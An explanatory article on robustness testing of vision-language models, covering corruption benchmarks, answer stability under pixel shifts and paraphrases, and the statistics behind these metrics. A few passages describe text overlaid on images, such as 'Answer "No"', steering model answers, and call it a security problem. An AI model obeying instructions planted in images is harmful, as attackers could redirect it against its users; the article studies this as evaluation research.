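# Robustness testing of vision-language models, and why robustness is not reliable capability

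## What does it mean to test a vision-language model's robustness?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces a text answer. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. Robustness testing measures how much the answers change or worsen when a tester alters the input in a controlled way, for instance by blurring the photograph, shifting it a few pixels or rewording the question. The practice comes from computer vision, where testers corrupt images by graded amounts, and from the "fuzz testing" of ordinary software. Robustness tests produce several numbers that are easy to confuse, and a model can do well on one of them while being bad at the task.

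### From picture to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts, and Qwen3-VL is a typical example (Qwen, 2025). A vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. A connector, which Qwen calls a "merger", converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". The language model then processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as a single sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains the earlier Qwen2.5-VL in the same way, with the patch vectors going into the language model's context like any other token.

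Vision-language models differ in how closely their parts are integrated. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5 as a fairly direct bridge between an image encoder and a language model. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) it still passes every image through an encoder first.

The language model receives an image as visual tokens rather than pixels. Shifting a photograph by two pixels makes every patch cover a slightly different piece of the scene, so every visual token can change even though a person would notice nothing. Rewording the question changes the text tokens but not the image encoder's output. A wrong answer can come from the processing of the image or of the text, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

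These tests usually use visual question answering, in which a model is given an image and a question in ordinary language and must return an accurate answer in ordinary language. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in *VQA*, with uses such as helping visually impaired people in mind, and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Many of the answers are only a few words long, so a program can mark them. Robustness testers depend on automatic marking because they need to mark answers to the same question dozens of times.

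### One photograph, three alterations

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, a photograph and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model said yes. When they shifted the image two pixels to the left, moving the strip cut off at the left edge to the right edge, it said no. It also said no when they reworded the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" The probability of its answer changed a lot, so these were not small shifts around fifty-fifty.

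Suppose a tester starts with a photograph of butterflies and a question about it. This pair is the *seed*, and each controlled change to the photograph or question is a *perturbation*.

The strength of a blur is called its *severity*, which here is the radius. At a small radius, anyone can still count the butterflies, so the expected answer stays the same and a changed answer is a mistake. At a large enough radius, no one can count them. Somewhere in between, the test starts to measure whether the picture still contains the answer rather than how well the model performs.

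A paraphrase keeps the expected answer only if it means the same thing as the original. For the question "Are there two monarch butterflies in the picture?", dropping the word "monarch" could change the answer if the picture also shows a third butterfly of another species. Even the original wording is ambiguous, because if the picture showed three monarchs, some people would answer yes and others no.

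A completely new question might be "How many butterflies would be left if one flew away?" The picture is the same and the question still requires counting, but the seed's answer no longer applies. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write test questions and mixes all of these alterations. Its example starts with a red apple and the question of what colour it is. The alterations include flipping the image, adjusting its colours, and asking new questions such as "What color is the apple not?" Adjusting the colours may change the right answer to a question about colour.

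The *oracle* is whatever determines the expected answer and whether the model's output is wrong. It can be a rule, a person or another model acting as judge. If a test only blurs the image mildly, the tester can reuse the original input's answer, but if it asks a new question, a person or model has to look at the image again.

### Robust, stable, reliable

The difference between robustness and stability is easiest to see in two formulas that predate VLMs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote them for image classifiers. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, $c$ a corruption such as fog, and $\varepsilon$ a slight perturbation. They define

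$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)$$

$$\text{perturbation robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,P\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)$$

The first is the average chance of a correct answer on a corrupted image. The second is the average chance that the answer stays the same when the image is corrupted, and it does not use the correct label $y$.

*Robustness* proper means that accuracy holds up under perturbation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports it as a *robustness drop*, which is clean accuracy (the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs) minus accuracy under the perturbation, in percentage points. *Stability* means that the model gives the same answer to every variant of a seed, right or wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure it by the entropy of the answers to all the variants, including the original, $-\sum_a p_a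 \log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of variants that got answer $a$. The entropy is zero only when every variant got the same answer.

*Reliable capability* is a much larger claim. It means that the model answers correctly across the whole range of inputs that require an ability. No test set contains that whole range, which for counting includes images of coins, images of people half hidden behind a fence, and questions in any wording that a reasonable person would understand.

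For one seed, and variants that leave the expected answer alone, stability and correctness combine in four ways. Assume that the photograph does show two butterflies:

| | Right on the seed | Wrong on the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "Yes" to the seed and to every variant | "No" to the seed and to every variant |
| Unstable | "Yes" to the seed, "no" after a two-pixel shift | "No" to the seed, "yes" after a slight blur |

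A seed in the top right cell lowers clean accuracy but adds nothing to the robustness drop. A model that answered "no" to every question would have perfect stability and a drop of zero. Seeds in the bottom right cell can make the drop negative, because the perturbation turns wrong answers into right ones. Based on the averages that Saxena and colleagues report, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark, is about half a point higher over all their corruptions than on clean images. Some research excludes the right-hand column by definition. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge deliberately misleading images, counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if the model was correct on the original.

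The top left cell is the best result, but it doesn't show reliable capability either. A model that answered "yes" to every question of the form "Are there two…?" would fall in that cell on this seed. NaturalBench, one of the datasets that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, helps guard against this by pairing each question with two images that have different answers.

Research on AI agents uses "reliability" in another sense. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as independent of raw capability. A later review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), uses the same four dimensions. The 2026 agent paper by Rabanser and colleagues scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed.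 An agent that fails every run gets $(0-1)^2 = 1$, the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. This design is sensible if the aim is to measure something that accuracy misses, but it means that an agent can be reliable in this sense and still be consistently wrong.

### Three quantities

A *fixed perturbation suite* is a list of perturbations and severities that the tester settles before testing the target model. Say the suite has $K$ entries, counting each severity separately, and the tester applies all of them to $N$ seeds. Write $c_{ik} = 1$ if the model answers seed $i$ correctly under perturbation $k$, and $c_{ik} = 0$ if it does not. The first quantity is average accuracy over the suite:

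$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}$$

The second is the share of seeds that the model answers correctly under every perturbation in the suite:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\, c_{ik}$$

The minimum is 1 only if the whole row for that seed is correct, so one slip loses the seed.

Two models can have the same average accuracy but very different $A_{\text{all}}$. For example, two models might be tested on 100 seeds with ten perturbations each. The first answers every original correctly but fails each seed under exactly one perturbation, so its average accuracy across the perturbations is 90% and its $A_{\text{all}}$ is zero. The second fails ten seeds under every perturbation and always gets the other ninety right, so its average accuracy and $A_{\text{all}}$ are both 90%. A user who could learn which ten seeds to avoid would much prefer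 the second model.

In *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities on ten variants of each of 501 seed questions in visual mathematics. For all 14 models they tested, $A_{\text{all}}$ was close to half of $A_{\text{avg}}$ or lower. Their variants go beyond mild perturbations, though. A program picks new numbers or a new graph and computes the new answer, so a model that gave the same answer to every variant would often be wrong.

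Zou and colleagues call $A_{\text{all}}$ "worst-case accuracy", which is easy to confuse with Saxena and colleagues' "worst-case drop", the largest fall in accuracy over the whole dataset that any one perturbation causes. In the example above, the first model has a worst-case drop of only ten points, because no single perturbation makes it fail on more than a tenth of the seeds. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, because it fails on every seed under at least one perturbation.

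The third quantity isn't a percentage. It is a search problem:

$$\text{find } (I, Q) \in V \ \text{ such that } \ M(I, Q) \neq y(I, Q)$$

The goal is to find any image $I$ and question $Q$, among the valid inputs $V$, for which the model's answer $M(I,Q)$ differs from the expected answer $y(I,Q)$. The input need not resemble any seed. In *adaptive search*, the tester or the program uses the model's earlier answers to choose what to try next.

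Without $V$ the problem is trivial, since any model will "fail" when given a grey smear and a question about butterflies. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) offered a workable rule for defining $V$ in its design for a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, but it counted only if a panel of human judges agreed unanimously that it was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. The equivalent for counting would be to allow only pictures and questions for which careful people all arrive at the same number.

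Finding a failure also differs from measuring how often failures happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two tasks for systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. Falsification means searching for any condition that makes the system break its specification. Estimating the probability of failure also requires a model of how often each condition occurs in the real environment. Even a hundred wrong answers found by a search don't show how often the model would fail in use, because the search was looking for failures. If little effort went into the search, finding no wrong answers is only weak evidence that failures are rare.

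### Where the methods come from

The fixed suite is modelled on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in the same 2019 paper. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset, and applied 15 kinds of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, for 75 in all. They fixed the set partly to stop researchers from changing the test or picking corruptions that flattered their own method. They also discouraged training on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how classifiers cope with corruptions that are new to them. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the amount that classifiers lost under corruption, relative to their own clean performance, hardly changed. VLM-RobustBench applies the same design to VLMs,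 with 133 settings that change the image but not the question.

Search has a messier history. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) got the idea for *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* when one of them was logged in over a phone line during a storm and line noise kept crashing basic programs. They wrote a random-character generator called "fuzz" and fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of UNIX. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version. The original fuzz did not mutate seed inputs or use earlier results to choose new ones, although people often cite the 1990 journal version of the paper as the start of testing by mutation.

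*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a seed as an input, usually a well-formed one, that the fuzzer modifies to make test cases. Tools such as AFL also record which parts of the program's code each test case reaches and use that record to choose what to modify next. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, reports that this kind of feedback is substantially better than random exploration at finding vulnerabilities. Xu and colleagues use the same loop for VLMs, with wrong answers as the feedback instead of code coverage.

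Fuzzing's method of detecting failures does not carry over to VLMs. Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs and explicitly ignored whether a program's output was correct, so their oracle was a file that the operating system wrote whenever a program crashed. A VLM hardly ever crashes. It returns a fluent sentence for almost any picture and question, so a tester searching for its mistakes has to establish the right answer for every new input.

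## What do image corruption tests show?

Image corruption tests score the model's answers about altered images against the original answers, which works as long as the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. VLM-RobustBench (Saxena et al., March 2026) has 49 kinds of alteration. Forty-two, such as blur, noise, fog and rotation, come in low, middle and high severity. The other seven, such as turning the image upside down, have no severity levels, which makes 133 settings in total.

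Saxena and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. Their main comparisons use the nine that answer immediately with a letter and exclude the two that reason at length first. The version they presented at the ICML conference covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same main findings.

The questions come from two multiple-choice benchmarks. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) covers 20 abilities, such as locating objects and recognising social relations. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version of a college-level exam, with up to ten options per question. Running 133 settings on every question would take a lot of computation, so Saxena and colleagues drew a 20% sample of each benchmark, which they report as 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

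### Measuring the loss against what the picture was worth

A model can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without the picture, and damaging the picture can't cost it those points. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model with the image removed. Write $\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on unaltered pictures, $\text{Acc}_{k,s}$ for accuracy under alteration $k$ at severity $s$, and $\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ for accuracy with no picture. The robustness drop, *visual gain* and *relative corruption error* are

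$$\Delta_{k,s} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{k,s}$$

$$\text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

$$\text{RCE}_{k,s} = \frac{\Delta_{k,s}}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%$$

Visual gain is the number of points the picture adds to a model's score. A relative corruption error of 100% means the model did no better with damaged pictures than with none. A negative value means it did better on damaged pictures than on clean ones. Averaged over the nine models, visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

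Two other measures focus on the bad cases. The worst-case drop is the largest $\Delta_{k,s}$, and the severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which the model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

### One model's row

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% with no picture, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Its mean relative corruption error over the 133 settings is 5.2%, so its accuracy drops by an average of $0.052 \times 48.2 \approx 2.5$ points, which, taken alone, suggests that damaged pictures have little effect on its accuracy.

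The model's worst-case drop is 30.2 points, to 60.0% accuracy. Seven of the 133 settings cause a severe failure, which for this model means a loss of more than 9.0 points. Five of them are enlargement at high severity (30.2 points), elastic distortion at high severity (27.0), enlargement at middle severity (14.2), strong zoom blur (12.3) and strong solarisation (10.5), which inverts the brighter pixels. These five account for more than a quarter of all the accuracy the model loses across the suite. The other two must be on/off transforms, because no other graded setting lowers accuracy by as much as nine points. Of the 42 low-severity alterations, 31 lower accuracy by one point or less.

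The mean drop also depends on which alterations the suite includes. Ten of the 42 graded alterations change colour or tone, and most of those do little harm. Removing them would make the mean drop larger without any change to the model.

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of this kind. Its problem setup gives each corruption a probability of occurring in real life, but its reported averages count every corruption equally, as do those of Saxena and colleagues. Such an average would equal the performance loss in real use only if all the settings occurred equally often. For example, if an app enlarges every screenshot before sending it to the model, its users get the bad setting every time.

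The worst case also depends on the list of settings tested. It is the worst of 133 chosen in advance, and a search over corruption strengths might find a worse one.

### Mild damage that hurts and heavy damage that doesn't

The best-known result of VLM-RobustBench is that low-severity glass blur, which looks like a view through slightly frosted glass, costs the nine models 8.1 points on average on MMBench. Darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness costs them 1.6. These are the mean drops for the three Qwen models on MMBench, in percentage points:

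| Alteration | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsampling") | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Darkening | 0.23 | 0.23 | 3.99 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The darkening figures are hard to reconcile. If the three Qwen models lost 4.0 points and the mean loss across all nine models was 1.6, the other six lost only about 0.4 on average. Yet those six changed more right answers to wrong ones under darkening than the Qwen models did. Glass blur does more harm than darkening whichever figure is right.

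The loss of 8.1 points at "low" severity is real, and people can easily read the altered picture, but it is weaker evidence that models fail on mild damage in general. Testers assign the severity labels, and different alterations have no common scale, so "low" for one can't be compared with "high" for another. Glass blur also does less harm as severity rises. The standard recipe shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, and Saxena and colleagues list only the amount of smoothing as changing between severities. If the shuffling stays the same, more smoothing probably hides some of it, so the "low" setting may be the harshest of the three for a model that cuts pictures into small patches.

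Enlargement and elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, do the most harm. Strong enlargement is the worst setting on MMBench for every model, with drops of 26.3 to 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that both alterations disturb the small patches the vision encoder uses, while darkening and compression leave the layout of each patch intact. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing encoders with different patch sizes. They list the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6) but no further processing. If their code crops the enlarged picture to its original size, most of the scene is lost, and the drop has little to do with patches.

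People would also fail on some of the heavily damaged pictures. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* tested human annotators on a different dataset, with both the picture and the question corrupted, and they got about 80% right. Without a similar human score for VLM-RobustBench, it's unclear how much of a 25-point drop under strong elastic distortion comes from a weakness in the model.

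### When the alteration changes the right answer

The nine models lose 10.3 points on MMBench when the picture is turned upside down, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 high-severity alterations cause. Inverting the colours lowers scores by 10.1 points, and a left-right flip lowers them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models have strong priors about orientation.

But some of the correct answers must have changed. Suppose a photograph shows a dog to the left of a tree, and the question is which side of the tree the dog is on. After a left-right flip, the correct answer is "right", but the marking scheme still lists "left". A model that reads the flipped picture correctly therefore loses the point, while one that ignores the picture may keep it. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for the question "What colour is the bus?"

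MMBench has many questions whose correct answers could change when the image is flipped. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), it tests object position and spatial relations. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) adds that it tests reading text, which a left-right flip turns into mirror writing. Liu and colleagues spread their questions roughly evenly over 20 abilities, so each ability has about 5% of them. If position and spatial relations make up a tenth of the questions and a flip changes half of those answers, a perfect model would lose five points. This estimate is a guess, but it is large compared with the measured 6.9. Saxena and colleagues publish their losses by category only as averages over all the alterations, so the share due to changed answers remains unknown. The simplest remedy would be to have people answer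 the questions again with the flipped images.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding flipped images to the training data. If developers did that and kept the original answers, they would teach the model to confuse left and right.

In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with questions about how objects relate to each other. They left out geometric corruptions because these change the layout of the scene and so invalidate the answers. They did rotate pictures by a quarter turn and keep the answers, arguing that people mentally turn a sideways photograph upright. That argument is reasonable for a street scene but less so for a table photographed from above.

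The effect of rotation varied widely between question sets. GPT-5.1 fell from 80.2% to 78.5% on yes/no questions from R-Bench, but from 89.8% to 58.8% on yes/no questions from MMRel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 64.0% to 30.5% on MMRel. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, so an inability to see the picture doesn't explain a score of 30.5%. The model may have been describing the scene as it appeared on its side, where "left of" becomes "above", so that its answers systematically differed from the expected ones.

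Some evidence counts against this charitable reading. When Shin and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was rotated, its accuracy barely improved. They tried this on a third set, Reefknot, where rotation had lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by only four to six points. When software turned the Reefknot pictures upright first, GPT-5.1 got 95.0% on multiple-choice questions about actions, almost the same as its 95.4% on unrotated pictures.

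On R-Bench, GPT-5.1 scores 80.15% on clean images. Mild blur, noise and pixelation each leave its accuracy very slightly higher, and extra colour saturation lowers it by 2.1 points. The paper reports a loss of 9 to 12 points for each of these corruptions because it mistakenly subtracts the R-Bench scores from 89.83%, the model's clean score on MMRel. On MMRel itself, the losses are between 2.5 and 4.3 points.

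### How many points are noise?

Saxena and colleagues call a drop of one point or less "benign". On 532 questions, one point is about five questions, so it matters how much a drop would change with a different sample.

For a single accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With $p = 0.35$ and $N = 532$ this is 2.1 points. That overstates the uncertainty of a drop, because the model answers the *same* questions with clean and damaged pictures and most of the luck cancels out. Both *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend this kind of paired comparison. If $b$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, then

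$$\Delta = b - c, \qquad \text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

For low-severity alterations on MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues give averages of $b = 2.16\%$ and $c = 1.74\%$. The standard error is then about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the threshold for labeling an alteration "benign". An alteration with no effect would miss that label about one time in eight, and one that actually lowers the score by two points would receive it about as often.

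The true sample also seems to be smaller than 532 questions. Qwen3-VL-4B's clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro is 31.5%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to that. All nine clean accuracies are consistent with 324 questions. Saxena and colleagues also say they sampled from 2,658 questions, but Yue and colleagues have only 1,730 in the standard format. With 324 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points.

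MMBench has a milder version of the problem. Saxena and colleagues drew their sample from 4,329 rows in the development split, which holds only about 40% of the benchmark's 3,217 questions. The rows therefore probably include copies of the same question with the options in a different order. Liu and colleagues made such copies because their own scoring counts a question as right only if the model gets every version right. Copies don't bias the average much, but the 869 sampled rows then carry less information than 869 separate questions would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which accounts for this.

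None of this casts doubt on the large effects. If the rows are independent, the standard error for Qwen3-VL-8B is roughly 1.2 points on the drop of about eight points from glass blur, and about 1.7 points on the 30.2-point drop from enlargement. Both effects appear in all nine models.

Sampling noise weakens the claim that severity is a poor guide to difficulty, at least on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues found that a model's drop in score shrinks somewhere between low and high severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. But the mean drop on MMMU-Pro is only about 0.4 points at low severity, 0.9 at middle and 1.7 at high. With steps that small and a standard error of about a point, results will often come out in the wrong order even if difficulty rises steadily. Saxena and colleagues argue that fixed random seeds make the reversals "true model behavior rather than sampling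 variance". Fixed seeds guarantee the same result when the same questions are run again, but not when the questions are different.

### Why damage seems to help on MMMU-Pro

Qwen3-VL-4B scored half a point higher on MMMU-Pro with damaged pictures than with clean ones, giving it a mean relative corruption error of −6.8%. It beat its clean score in 74.4% of the 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model hardly relies on pictures for reasoning questions.

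But half a point is between one and two questions out of 324. All 133 drops are also measured from the same clean score, so the 99 drops behind the 74.4% are not separate pieces of evidence. If the model was unlucky on two questions in the clean run, every drop is 0.6 points too low.

Dividing by a small visual gain also makes losses look larger. For this model, strong enlargement and strong elastic distortion have a relative corruption error above 100%, and Saxena and colleagues call these settings "truly adversarial". The drop is 7.4 points against a visual gain of 7.1, so the model answered only one fewer of the 324 questions correctly with the damaged picture than with no picture.

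Yue and colleagues had removed the questions that at least three out of four text-only models could usually answer, but the nine models still average about 24% without the picture, compared with 36% with it and 12.8% for random guessing. Two thirds of their score doesn't depend on the picture, so damaging the picture can't lower the score much.

The two models that reason before answering have higher accuracy on clean images, so they can lose more points when images are corrupted. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, against 35.2% for the direct version. Corruption lowers its accuracy by 3.8 points on average and 23.1 at worst, against about 0.5 and 9.0 for the direct version. The reasoning version is less robust by these measures, but its average accuracy on corrupted images is still more than ten points higher.

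### Bigger models are not reliably more robust

In VLM-RobustBench, severe-failure rates differ more by model family than by number of parameters. On MMBench, the rate is 3.8% to 5.3% for the three Qwen models and 8.3% to 9.8% for the three InternVL models, with no steady trend by size in either family. Saxena and colleagues also fitted trend lines within families, but lines fitted to two or three models mean very little. The range of model sizes is also narrow, since the largest model, Qwen3-VL-30B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

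Other tests gave similar results. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions with increasingly corrupted inputs, found InternVL2.5-8B among the most robust models, alongside Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is nine times as large. The design of the vision encoder may partly explain this. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 versions of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, in which the architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

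The 2024 benchmark by Ishmam and colleagues has the most extreme example of a model that is more robust but less accurate. They applied 14 corruptions at five severities to 3,000 pictures and tested six models. The smallest, ViLT, has 87 million parameters and lost an average of 7.8% of its accuracy on clean pictures. LLaVA-13B, which is about 150 times larger, lost 9.2%. ViLT also ranked first on a combined score built from five error measures, except when plain average error got most of the weight, which put LLaVA-13B first. But LLaVA-13B was more accurate on the corrupted pictures, scoring 72.5% to ViLT's 65.7%, so it would be the better choice for answering a question about a blurry photograph.

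## How stable are answers under small shifts and rewording?

Strong blur and elastic distortion make a picture hard to read, which partly explains wrong answers about it. Rosenfeld and colleagues, the source of the butterfly example, tested changes that are mostly too mild to explain wrong answers in this way. They found that answers changed on a minority of questions, and that the model was wrong much more often on those questions than on the rest.

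### Twenty-seven versions of one picture

Rosenfeld and colleagues altered each picture in 27 ways:

- eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, with the strip cut off at one edge moved to the other
- eight small changes to the margin, which add a blank border of 4 to 16 pixels or crop the same amount
- three versions shrunk to 90% of their size, two of them with a black or white border that restores the original dimensions
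- two rotations, 30 degrees each way
- six versions with red text near the middle, such as *Answer "No"*

The language model Qwen3-8B also wrote ten paraphrases of each question and translated each question into 11 languages, adding a request to answer in English. The questions came from NaturalBench (7,600 questions about photographs), TextVQA (text visible in photographs), DocVQA (documents) and SeedBench (about 14,000 questions on abilities such as counting and locating objects). The open models were Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision. Random sampling was off, so the same input should always get the same answer.

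A seed is *visually stable* if the original picture and all 27 versions get the same answer, which makes the answer entropy zero. It is *textually stable* if all wordings of the question get the same answer. Entropy also distinguishes mild instability from severe instability. If 27 of the 28 answers are "yes" and one is "no", the entropy is 0.15 (using natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for a yes/no question.

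Two further measures count changes across a whole dataset:

$$\widetilde{AV} = \frac{\text{altered inputs that change the original answer}}{\text{all altered inputs}}$$

$$\widetilde{V} = \frac{\text{seeds with at least one changed answer}}{\text{all seeds}}$$

### Where the changed answers fall

In each pair of NaturalBench results, the first number is $\widetilde{AV}$ and the second is $\widetilde{V}$, both in per cent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were tested on only the first 560 images.

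| Alteration (versions) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift (8) | 6 / 17 | 8 / 19 | 7 / 17 |
| Border or crop (8) | 7 / 17 | 8 / 18 | 7 / 17 |
| Rotation (2) | 8 / 17 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 16 |
| Shrinking (1) | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
| Shrinking plus border (2) | 8 / 9 | 8 / 11 | 8 / 10 |
| Overlaid text (6) | 9 / 25 | 34 / 92 | 12 / 41 |
| All 27 | 7 / 36 | 14 / 93 | 8 / 49 |

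For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% of altered inputs change the answer, and 36% of seeds are affected at least once. If every alteration had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, the second figure would be much higher:

$$1 - 0.93^{27} \approx 0.86$$

The average seed has $0.07 \times 27 \approx 1.9$ changed answers. Since 64% of seeds have none, the rest must average about five each, which means each alteration to those questions has roughly a one-in-five chance of changing the answer.

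Some of this clustering occurs because some of the alterations are nearly identical. A shrunken picture with a black border is almost the same as one with a white border, and the two change the answers to nearly the same questions. But the clustering remains even if each of the six kinds of alteration counts as a single try. If the kinds were independent, the share of seeds unaffected by any of them would be the product of the shares unaffected by each, $0.83^3 \times 0.92 \times 0.91 \times 0.75 \approx 0.36$. The alterations would then affect 64% of seeds, but they actually affect about 36%.

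Changed answers can also cluster on one seed because the model got only the original picture wrong. All 27 altered versions then count as changed answers, even though the model answered them correctly. This can't be the usual case, because the average affected seed has only about five changes.

The share of affected seeds grows with the number of tries, so it's a poor way to compare alterations. Sideways shifts affect 17% of seeds and shrinking alone affects 8%, but there are eight shifts and only one shrunken version. Per input, shrinking does slightly more damage.

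Among the other open models, the share of affected seeds ranges from 23% for LLaVA-1.5 to 52% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. LLaVA-1.5 is the oldest of the group, and its good result may partly reflect a milder test. Its preprocessing reduces every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to about 1.3 pixels.

Stability also depends on the kind of question. On SeedBench, sideways shifts affect Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

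### Text written on the picture

Overlaid text affects 92% of seeds for GPT-4o, but on average only about two of the six texts change its answer, so the figure does not show that the model ignores the picture almost entirely. One of the six texts is a command to answer "I don't know", and if GPT-4o nearly always obeyed it, that alone would produce a figure close to 92%. In that case, the test would measure whether the model follows instructions written in the image. Following them is a security problem, since attackers can hide instructions in images, but it is a different weakness from misjudging a photograph because it moved by four pixels.

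Text written on a picture can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the text is right. Writing *Answer "No"* on the picture lowers accuracy from 73% to 52% when the correct answer is "yes", and raises it from 81% to 92% when the correct answer is "no". On multiple-choice questions, where the text names none of the options, accuracy changes by at most one percentage point.

The 17–19% figures for small shifts in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash may well be out of date. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer generations have since replaced both models. Comparable figures for those generations would be more useful here. Overlaid text still misled a later Gemini model, though. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) reports that displaying a wrong answer option as text on the video frames lowered accuracy on the VideoMME benchmark from 74.1% to 58.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro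 and from 42.7% to 7.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A score of 7.1% on four-option questions is far below chance, so Qwen3-VL-8B must have been choosing the option it read on the screen.

### Rewording the question

On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the same answer to all ten paraphrases for 67% of seeds and the same answer across all the languages for 61%. Only 43% of seeds are stable under picture changes, paraphrases and translation together.

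Rosenfeld and colleagues relied on instructing the language model to write equivalent questions. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of yes/no questions about chest X-rays, used a much stricter procedure. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases per question, and GPT-5-mini then kept only those it judged would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. About 3.5 per question remained, or 92,856 in all. A second judge model agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% of a sample. GPT-4 was instructed to try risky patterns such as negation, so the rejection rate doesn't apply to NaturalBench. It does suggest that some of the measured textual instability comes from paraphrases that changed the question.

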